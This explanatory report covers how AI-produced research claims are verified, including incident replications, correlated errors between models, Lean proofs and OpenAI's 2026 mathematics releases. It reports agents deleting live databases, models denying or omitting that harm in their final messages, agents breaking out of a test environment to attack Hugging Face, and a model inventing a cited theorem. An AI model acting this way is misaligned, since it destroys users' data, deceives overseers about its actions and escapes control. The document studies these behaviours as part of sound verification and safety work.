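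A match doesn't prove that the reproducer used the original method, much less that the method was right. Two differences from the original can cancel out, for instance when one choice of stars raises the estimate and a correction lowers it. An agent that keeps adjusting its analysis until it gets the published value of 2.7 is even more likely to match for the wrong reasons, since that value lies well within the range of reasonable results. This is a good reason to hide the published value from the reproducer, or at least to fix the analysis variants in advance.

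A mismatch doesn't refute the claim either. Eleven variants missed the published value, but each was a reasonable reading of the paper. Together they show that the text doesn't determine the number, not that the authors chose badly. A mismatch would be much stronger evidence against a claim if the authors had specified every step and the reproducer had followed them all.

A reproducer with this much room for choice should probably report the range of results. "Between 2.2 and 3.5 kiloparsecs, depending on three choices" is more informative than "reproduced" or "not reproduced".

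Ambiguity of this kind may be common. Wang and colleagues also examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*, and eleven of them left at least one choice to whoever tried to reproduce the work. One paper gave three different simulation counts (330, 1,000 and 200) for what appeared to be the same test. The researchers stress that these are not proven errors, and some may come from text that their software garbled. The sample is also small and covers only one field. Their own preprint still has blanks for the model names, the number of runs and the code's address, so nobody can yet repeat their study exactly.

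### Reproducing an incident

Reproduction can also test a claim about why something happened. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. Reports attributed this to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live website. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this and many similar explanations with a system called ROGUE-AI.

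They began with 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents and compared each with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model name. For suitable incidents, the system built an offline copy of the situation and a second copy, the control, without the supposed cause. In the Replit test, an agent was told to fix a bug without changing the live system, but running the ordinary software tests would wipe a table in the live database. In the control, the same tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

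The quantity of interest is the difference

$$\tau = P(\text{harm with the cause present}) - P(\text{harm with the cause removed}),$$

where the experimenter decides whether the cause is present. Across all the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the cause present (18%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%), so $\tau$ was about 18 percentage points. The other four models had rates between 19% and 33% with the cause present and at most 1% without it.

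The study reports success in 96 of 108 tests, or 89%. A test counted as reproduced if the harm occurred in a single run, and the figure combines quite different outcomes:

| When the harm occurred | Tests |
|---|---|
| In the main runs, with at least one of five current models | 57 |
| Only with older or weaker models | 23 |
| Only after changes to the test, such as more time or a missing product detail | 16 |
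| Never | 12 |

Only 32 tests showed a statistically significant difference from the control. The 23 tests that needed older or weaker models suggest that current models no longer make those mistakes.

Programs checked for harm by inspecting files, database records, sent mail and similar traces. The agents' final messages would have been unreliable evidence, because Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

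A successful test shows that the reported cause can produce the reported harm, but only the company's own records could show whether it did so in the actual incident. A failed test doesn't rule out the cause, because many reports leave out the conversation that led up to the harmful step, and the builders had to guess at it. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets of tests produced harm at almost the same overall rate but agreed on only 6 incidents. Relying on a single rebuild of an incident would therefore be unwise.

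### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents now do much of the reproducing, so it matters whether a second model is likely to repeat the first one's error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

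One pair was far more alike. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often over the whole set, so there was hardly a question that only one of them got wrong. The table compares them with two imaginary models that are each wrong on 22% of questions but whose errors are independent:

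| Out of 100 questions | The actual pair | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78 | 61 |
| Only the first wrong | About 0 | 17 |
| Only the second wrong | About 0 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 22 | 5 |

Suppose the second model is used to check the first by answering the same questions afresh. A checker whose errors were independent of the first model's would correctly answer 17 of the 22 questions the first model got wrong, and the disagreements would reveal those errors. The actual second model would reveal almost none of the errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a user who chose them because they had different makers would have had no warning.

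The pair is an extreme case, but choosing models from different companies generally helps only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in this data set, and about 7 points more often in another. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so the two best models available may be less independent than a weaker pair.

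Other studies found the same pattern on different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3.

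Some questions have an especially tempting wrong answer, so a certain amount of agreement is to be expected. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with the measure

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}},$$

where agreement means that two models are wrong in the same way, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. The expected figure takes into account each model's error rate and the pull of each question's wrong answers, so a $\kappa$ of 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce. Among 38 models, pairs that wrote in the most similar ways averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs 0.086. Choosing models that write differently might therefore help, though the study didn't test whether it does, and even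 the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

These studies are about answering questions, whereas a reproducer that runs code gets feedback from the results, which may correct some shared mistakes. But in the ROGUE-AI tests, where agents took actions, the choice of model explained only 2% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and the choice of test explained 75%. All five models caused harm in 18 tests, and none did in 51. The ROGUE-AI researchers also returned 208 harmful runs to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again. They classed only 14 as rare slips, mistakes that the model seldom repeated. A second run is good for catching such slips, but it will probably miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

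The more often two models fail together, the less their agreement adds to the probability that a claim is true. Using a different kind of check is usually better than adding another model. When the two copies of a model both trusted equal record counts, a ten-line program that compared the files would have been more useful than a third agent's opinion.

### What reproduction costs

Computing costs are often modest. A run in the RECLAIM test cost $12.21 on average, but most runs failed, so each confirmed reproduction cost $66. ROGUE-AI's tests cost $3.28 each to build, and running the whole set on another model costs between $0.54 and $47.

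People's time is usually the larger expense. Experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, while a language model could do it for about $66. Agents can also speed up reproduction itself. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working with an agent reproduced papers in less than half the time taken by people working alone. The real saving may be larger, because a fifth of those working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

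Easier replication also makes it easier to accuse people of errors. Pielke describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers written by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, which listed 147 problems as serious. The audit appeared without its code or data, so outsiders could not rerun it. A reported failure to reproduce a result is also a claim and needs the same evidence as the original.

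### Results that nobody else can obtain

Some results cannot be reproduced independently, no matter how much anyone spends. They include one-off actions such as sending an email, for which verifiers have to rely on an end-state check and a protected log instead.

Sometimes outsiders can reproduce only part of an event. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The breakout depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems that outsiders can't rebuild. The ROGUE-AI researchers therefore tested only an earlier step, in which agents with impossible tasks began asking one another for help on a message board. When a settings file listed a message board, 11 of 35 agents that lacked a necessary key posted requests for it. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents posted. This result supports one part of the account, but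 the evidence for the attack itself still comes from the investigators' records.

A result can also depend on an unreleased model, in which case only the developer and people it gives access to can rerun the experiment. A released model may later become unavailable, as happened with the browser agent that logged itself out. Testing a similar model might show that the claim is plausible, but the result would be about a different model. The original claim can still be referenced or independently reviewed. Whoever records the claim should note that reproduction wasn't possible, so that nobody mistakes the missing reproduction for a failed one.

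## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave open

Unreleased models are less of an obstacle to verification in mathematics. If a model writes a proof in a language that a program can check, outsiders can repeat the check without access to the model. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than a hundred such proofs together with many others that no program had checked.

### How Lean checks a proof

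Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that checks them. Consider a toy version of the storage routine that "packs" a whole number by adding a key to it and "unpacks" it by taking the key away again. The theorem that unpacking restores the original takes two lines:

```lean
theorem unpack_pack (n k : Nat) : n + k - k = n :=
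  Nat.add_sub_cancel n k
```

The top line is the statement. It concerns any two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the original `n` and the key `k`. The bottom line is the proof, which applies a theorem from Lean's library to these two numbers. Lean then does the following:

1. It checks that the statement makes sense, for example that `n` and `k` are things one can add.
2. It works out what the library theorem proves about `n` and `k`, which is `n + k - k = n`.
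3. It compares this with the statement and accepts the proof because they match.

If an agent had cited `Nat.add_comm n k` instead, Lean would have rejected the proof, because that theorem proves `n + k = k + n`. The library theorem has its own proof, which Lean checks in the same way, and so on down to definitions and a few axioms, which are assumed without proof.

Research proofs can run to thousands of lines. People and agents write them largely with tactics, which Wolfram's *AI for Mathematics* defines as commands or strategies for making progress on a proof. A tactic may search blindly or contain a bug, but it has to produce a complete proof, which a small part of Lean called the kernel then checks. Because of this check, an unreliable agent doesn't weaken an accepted result. The kernel could also have a bug, so programmers have written separate kernels that can check the same proof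 again.

Anyone can independently reproduce the verdict by downloading the file, installing the same version of Lean and running the check. This takes far less effort than following a long argument on paper, where a reader has to judge every step.

### What the check leaves open

Lean also accepts the statement `3 - 5 = 0`, because natural numbers can't be negative and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero. If the toy routine subtracted the key first and added it back later, a key of 5 would turn 3 into 0 and then into 5, losing the original. Someone who read the minus sign in the usual way would expect both versions to work.

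A research theorem can depend on hundreds of definitions, some of which the agent may have written itself. One wrong definition can make a hard theorem easy to prove, or make it a theorem about objects that don't exist. A Lean proof about the company's storage routine might also concern a simplified mathematical description of the routine rather than the code the company runs.

Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the informal one. An AI agent can do this, and a label such as "agent-reviewed" would accurately describe the result. But the agent's review is weaker evidence than a review by a mathematician who knows what the problem was supposed to mean, especially if the same model also found the proof and translated it into Lean.

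The axioms need checking too. Most of Lean's mathematical library rests on three standard axioms, but an author can add others, including the lemma that is hardest to prove. An author can also write "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. A proof with no "sorry" may still rely on an added axiom, so the absence of "sorry" alone doesn't show that every step was verified. Quartz (2026) took it to show this for ten proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026. Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem, so a reader can check for added ones in seconds.

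Some extra assumptions are reasonable. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from an advisory group of mathematicians, gives the example of a paper formalised except for accepted standard results. The group also wants formal proofs to come with a "challenge file" that contains the statement without its proof. A program called comparator uses this file to check whether the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement from permitted axioms. A reviewer can then concentrate on the statement and its definitions.

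This process does not show that a theorem is new or interesting. For example, `unpack_pack` passes the check but is neither.

### "Open" problems that already had solutions

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many unsolved problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from Erdős's list and made progress on eleven others. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

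A formal check would not have helped here. The published solutions could all have been correct, and Lean would have accepted correct translations of them. The false part was "previously unsolved", which is a negative claim about the whole literature. Bloom's list was a reference for it, but a weak one, since a problem could be on the list because one person had not come across the answer. (Finding scattered papers is still useful. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao considers literature searches a more immediate use for AI than solving the hardest open problems.)

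Tao maintains a public page that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems, with several caveats. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some have had little attention from experts, so the number solved is a poor measure of ability. A problem's open status is provisional, because a later search may find an older solution. Failed attempts also tend to go unreported, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the list.

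### The ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's next large announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with much stronger evidence. It presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems in fields such as sphere packing, group theory and the theory of codes. An internal version of Astra generated the arguments and formalised each one in Lean, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI credited the mathematics to the model but took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

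Outsiders could use the Lean proofs to check the theorems, but not the claim of novelty. OpenAI had first said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The theorems could still be new, but the announcement had overstated how much of the work was new.

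The cost figures were also incomplete. OpenAI said that the tokens (the units of text users pay for) needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at another model's public prices. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this to be the cost per problem and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. That number matters because solving ten problems out of twelve would be a very different achievement from solving ten out of a thousand.

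### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, after giving the model about 4,000 problems. It grouped the manuscripts into 372 families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not a count of discoveries.

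The release differed from the August one in several ways:

| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 10 | 372 families in 722 manuscripts |
| Lean proofs | All ten | About 42% of main results |
| Account of the model's reasoning | For each result | Shortened summaries for ten families |
| Problems attempted | Not stated | About 4,000 |
| Faults found afterwards | Missing citations in two results | Three manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised in the first day |

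The 42% figure comes from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It would amount to about 156 results if each family had one main result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower figure of 127 solved problems, or 34% of 372. The two articles may have counted different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two counts, as it had said it would. By either count, most of the main results had no Lean proof.

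OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data at different stages of verification and warned that results without a formal proof might have problems. It also promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. These disclosures are useful, but "raw research data" covers both a theorem that Lean has checked and an argument that perhaps nobody has read.

The first corrections came a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three, attached a notice to each explaining the gap, and revised 14 more. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an update to one outdated citation.

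*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Formalisation is very good at catching this kind of mistake, since Lean would reject a step that needed a plus where the author had written a minus. It is less reliable for some of the faults in the 14 revised manuscripts. A manuscript can state a theorem too broadly even though the Lean version states it correctly, and a reader would then rely on a claim that Lean never checked.

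The withdrawals also show why the manuscripts can't count as 722 separate pieces of evidence. One wrong sign brought down three of them.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI was still checking the manuscripts after it had announced them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

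### What mathematicians have found since

In all, OpenAI changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) in the first day. The share with faults is at least that high and may be higher, because many of the papers are over 100 pages long and nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection in that time.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, far below the overall rate of 42%. His sample is small, but it suggests that formal proofs may be unevenly spread across fields, perhaps because some fields depend on theory that nobody has yet written in Lean. The status of a particular result is therefore a better guide than the average.

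As of 29 November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals, although other manuscripts had needed corrections for errors that invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about results without Lean proofs. His expectation seems sensible, but it is one expert's forecast.

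The quality of the writing affects how quickly readers will find the errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the texts he saw and thought they cited other people's work better. A proof that experts can't follow may be correct, but the manuscript is only a referenced claim until they can follow it or Lean has checked it.

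Opinions on importance vary as widely. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had proved this would receive "an instant Fields Medal". Another result is a faster method for multiplying matrices, an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. The method is faster in theory, but according to one explanation that thezvi quotes, nobody has yet found a case where it saves time in practice.

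Later use of a result is probably a better guide to its importance than first reactions. OpenAI lists five papers that built on its model's May 2026 disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. It is too early for that kind of evidence on the October results.

### The claim about one agent and one prompt

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can pay to use.

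This claim and the theorems need separate grades. If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement from acceptable axioms, the theorem holds whether the proof took one prompt or a thousand, and whether or not a mathematician helped. Conversely, one agent may well have written a wrong proof from one prompt. A single result could have the following record:

| Claim | What an outsider can do | Level |
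|---|---|---|
| The formal statement has a proof | Run Lean on the published file | Independently reproduced, once someone has done so |
| The formal statement means what the manuscript says | Compare the two, including the definitions | Independently reviewed, if a specialist has done so |
| The result is new | Search the literature and ask specialists | Referenced, if the manuscript cites the earlier work |
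| One agent found the proof from one prompt | Read OpenAI's account | Unverified |

Sutherland came to the same conclusion about the last row. He said people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and people can replicate the results.

OpenAI said that the work on the zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for certain abelian varieties did not follow the usual procedure, and that people edited the zeta manuscript to make it easier to read. The best-known result in the release is therefore poor evidence of what one prompt can do.

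Releasing the model would be of limited help because the proofs are now public. A new version of the model may have learned them in training, and an agent with web access could look them up. A fair test would need the version that OpenAI used in its original runs, without web access, as well as the original prompts and all the problems, including those the model failed to solve. The 372 families are about 9% of 4,000, but that isn't the model's success rate. One family may answer several problems, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

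Mathematicians have traditionally cared much more about being able to check a proof than about being able to repeat its discovery. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on a mathematics blog at Columbia University, accepts this but argues that work with AI agents should follow the standards of experimental science. It calls for even a formalised proof to come with a detailed account of how the agents produced it, so that other researchers could use the same methods. The account would also help settle who had an idea first.

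Priority was already in dispute. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, but OpenAI denied this. Lean could confirm every step of that proof, but this would not be evidence for either side. Dated prompts and a full record of the agents' work would be far more relevant.

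### What the advisory group asks for

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine mathematicians and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI formed the group. AGMAI gives a slightly different account, in which OpenAI approached some members about an external board and they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to create an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that the members are unpaid and, apart from the usual confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

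The group published its recommendations on 29 September, after more than 600 people had replied to its survey. A week later OpenAI said it had drawn on them for the release. It followed some much more closely than others:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Not given |
| The prompts | Not published |
| A chain of thought for each result, at least in summary | Summaries for 10 of 372 families |
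| The time taken and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs where possible, and a clear statement of status | Proofs for about 42% of main results, and a general warning about the others |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose them | About 4,000 problems posed, but no data on which ones failed |
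| A scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub, with a public history of corrections |

thezvi does quote a line from the prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". So some of the wording is public, but a single line isn't enough for anyone to repeat the procedure.

The missing list of failures is probably the easiest gap to fix. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish it. If it did, other researchers could see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve and give the same problems to models they have access to. OpenAI would not need to release its model or reveal how it works.

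AGMAI also asked the laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI appeared to pay less attention to this request. The group can't enforce its recommendations, and each company remains responsible for its own decisions.

AGMAI's involvement is also easy to mistake for a review. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group stressed that taking part in the release did not mean validating the results, which mathematicians still had to examine. Engadget, however, wrote that the group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs. The nine members include some of the world's best-known mathematicians, but their advice on how to publish a proof does not raise the proof's evidence level.

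## Independent review by experts and by AI models

A proof counts as independently reviewed only if someone who knows the field has read it and judged whether it answers the question. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research problems for AI systems and examine the answers, has published a detailed record of what such readers find, which often includes faults that no rerun would reveal.

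### What a reviewer does that a rerun does not

One First Proof problem from February 2026 asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states. In the long run, the share of time it spent in each state had to match a given formula. The problem ruled out using the formula to define the process, because a standard method, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, can turn any such formula into a suitable process. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best answer obtained from a language model used this method anyway. A simulation of that answer would have matched the formula, so a reviewer would have noticed that it was trivial only by comparing it with the question.

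Correct answers to the wrong question can be very common. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) describes how Google had experts grade 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems. The experts judged 63 (31.5%) technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) also answered the problem as Erdős meant it.

A reviewer also checks the results that an argument relies on. In a later First Proof test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, then easily derived the required result from it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier paper contains no such theorem. The model had invented one that was essentially equivalent to the result it was supposed to prove. The derivation was valid, so checking the steps without opening the earlier paper would not have exposed the problem.

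Reviewers can also ask about alternatives the claimant never tried. Suppose the company's storage routine does save 30%, but an ordinary compression program would save 35%. Rerunning the routine would confirm the 30% but wouldn't reveal that the company doesn't need the routine.

Working code doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Those authors knew the questions best, although they may have favoured their own approach.

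### Who selects, pays and publishes

A competent reviewer may still depend on the organisation whose claim they are reviewing. How independent the reviewer is depends mainly on who selects them, who pays them, what they can see, and who decides what becomes public. Getting all of these right is hard, as outside testing of AI companies' models shows.

In late September 2026, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic had already announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access much like an employee's, which is far more than outside evaluators usually get. But Anthropic chose Accenture, which also has a separate business relationship with it to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two firms'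 press releases did not mention the potential conflict of interest.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. But it uses unreleased models and free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some of the people who worked on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees. Disclosure lets readers take these interests into account, though it doesn't remove them.

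SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, had too little time for a full review of Astra. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the release, but it got four. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio therefore narrowed its assessment. A lack of time doesn't make a reviewer less independent, but anyone who cites the review should mention its narrow scope.

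There are also no common rules about what an evaluator's report must include. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, while a company's system card may give the results with few details about the methods. No law requires outside evaluation, so the companies can largely set the terms of any evaluation.

Requiring a reviewer to have no ties to the claimant would be unrealistic. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A more practical rule would let someone other than the claimant choose the reviewer, and would require the reviewer to disclose any ties and publish the findings without needing the claimant's approval.

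Small teams can do something similar. The team behind ProofCouncil, a system for solving mathematical problems, used it on an open problem that a team member had submitted. The team sent the solution to three outside experts, who judged the results new and the argument "likely correct" (*ProofCouncil*, 2026). The team member and the experts later verified most of the proof together. This joint check was more thorough, but the experts' first judgment was probably more independent.

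### First Proof in February 2026

Eleven mathematicians organised the first round of First Proof without funding, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during the project. They chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved with proofs of about five pages or less. The proofs had never appeared on the internet, so a model could not look them up. The organisers published the problems with encrypted solutions, let anyone try the problems for about a week, and released the solutions on 13 February.

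They had also put the problems to the best publicly available models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could produce a confident proof for every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). On at least one problem, the sixth, ChatGPT said that it couldn't answer and offered a correct but weaker result instead, while Gemini claimed a proof that became vague where it mattered.

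Even the two correct proofs needed experts to put them in context. Tammy Kolda, who had set problem 10, found the model's solution better than her own. She then searched the literature and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited. Joe Kileel had published work closely related to problem 9 in 2024, so a model that found his paper would have found the problem easier.

Some of the errors were hard to locate. Mohammed Abouzaid could tell in advance that the proofs for problem 8 had a gap, because they brought different parts of a surface into a standard position without checking that the choices were compatible. But he found the exact error in one of them only after reading it carefully. The error was the claim that one could choose separate neighbourhoods for the edges and corners of the surface, which a reader without his knowledge would have had no reason to question.

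On 14 February, OpenAI posted its own ten attempts, produced by an unreleased model that was still in training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that six of them (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had "a high chance of being correct", based on feedback from experts. Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one. By 20 February, the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced OpenAI that its answer to problem 2 was wrong, which reduced the list of likely correct proofs to five (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

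The correction was quick and public, and OpenAI had worded its original claim cautiously. But experts had looked at the attempts before the announcement, which evidently wasn't enough. A correction can also be misreported. In March, The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported the change backwards, as a rise from five to six.

A correct proof would not have shown that the model found it alone. First Proof's rules did not allow mathematical help from people. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, asked it to expand parts of proofs after getting feedback from experts, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI said the process was less clean than it would like in a controlled evaluation.

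### The tests in June and October

The organisers ran the next round themselves, partly because some of the February solutions had been nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. It was also hard to tell how much people had contributed to those solutions. For the new round, each AI system got ten unpublished problems, 24 hours and no human help.

Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check an answer. The organisers gave the answers random animal names so that referees wouldn't know which system had written them. Two or three specialists then reported on each answer, and an editorial board reached these verdicts:

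| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random processes | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattices | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
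| 7. Topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Operator algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

"Flawless" means that only matters of style remained. An answer passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The organisers told referees to ask for only minor revisions if they thought another specialist could repair any error or gap so reliably that nobody would need to review the repair.

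By this standard, 17 of the 39 answers passed, and seven problems had at least one passing answer. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the referees. Momus did worst, but its developers reported technical faults that had corrupted parts of its run.

The referees repeatedly found that answers treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 depended on a theorem that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that any exceptions have probability zero, but cited it as if it held everywhere. This error removed the central difficulty of the problem, yet the organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding it.

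First Proof has a stronger arrangement for independent review than the company evaluations, in which an evaluator chooses its words about a company that controls its access. The mathematicians who set the problems suggested referees, and the organisers invited them, so the companies had no say in the choice. Every participant had to let First Proof publish its answers, logs and code. OpenAI and Anthropic donated money without conditions. The organisers used company donations for costs such as modest research funding for referees, but not to pay the editors or directors.

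The referees were not entirely detached, however. One found it "pretty shocking" that the UCLA answer to problem 2 cited older papers on the subject but not the referee's own. The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, so the referee was presumably Schwartz. He had a personal interest in the citation, but he was also the person most likely to recognise his own arguments and even their labels.

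In October, 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They could give negative scores for wrong proofs, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes this as a way of counting the burden that a wrong proof places on its reader. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, as First Proof (2026) announced. (The announcement says that each solved two more than in June, but the June verdicts give ProofCouncil only six. The organisers may have credited it with problem 6, where an outage had prevented an answer.)

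MerLean, a harness that used Astra and another OpenAI model, solved four problems, fewer than Astra alone. An open-weight system, built on a model that anyone can download, solved none. Anthropic's Siege answered five problems, three of them correctly, and left five blank. Its low score doesn't reflect that the blanks saved readers from checking five more proofs that might have been wrong.

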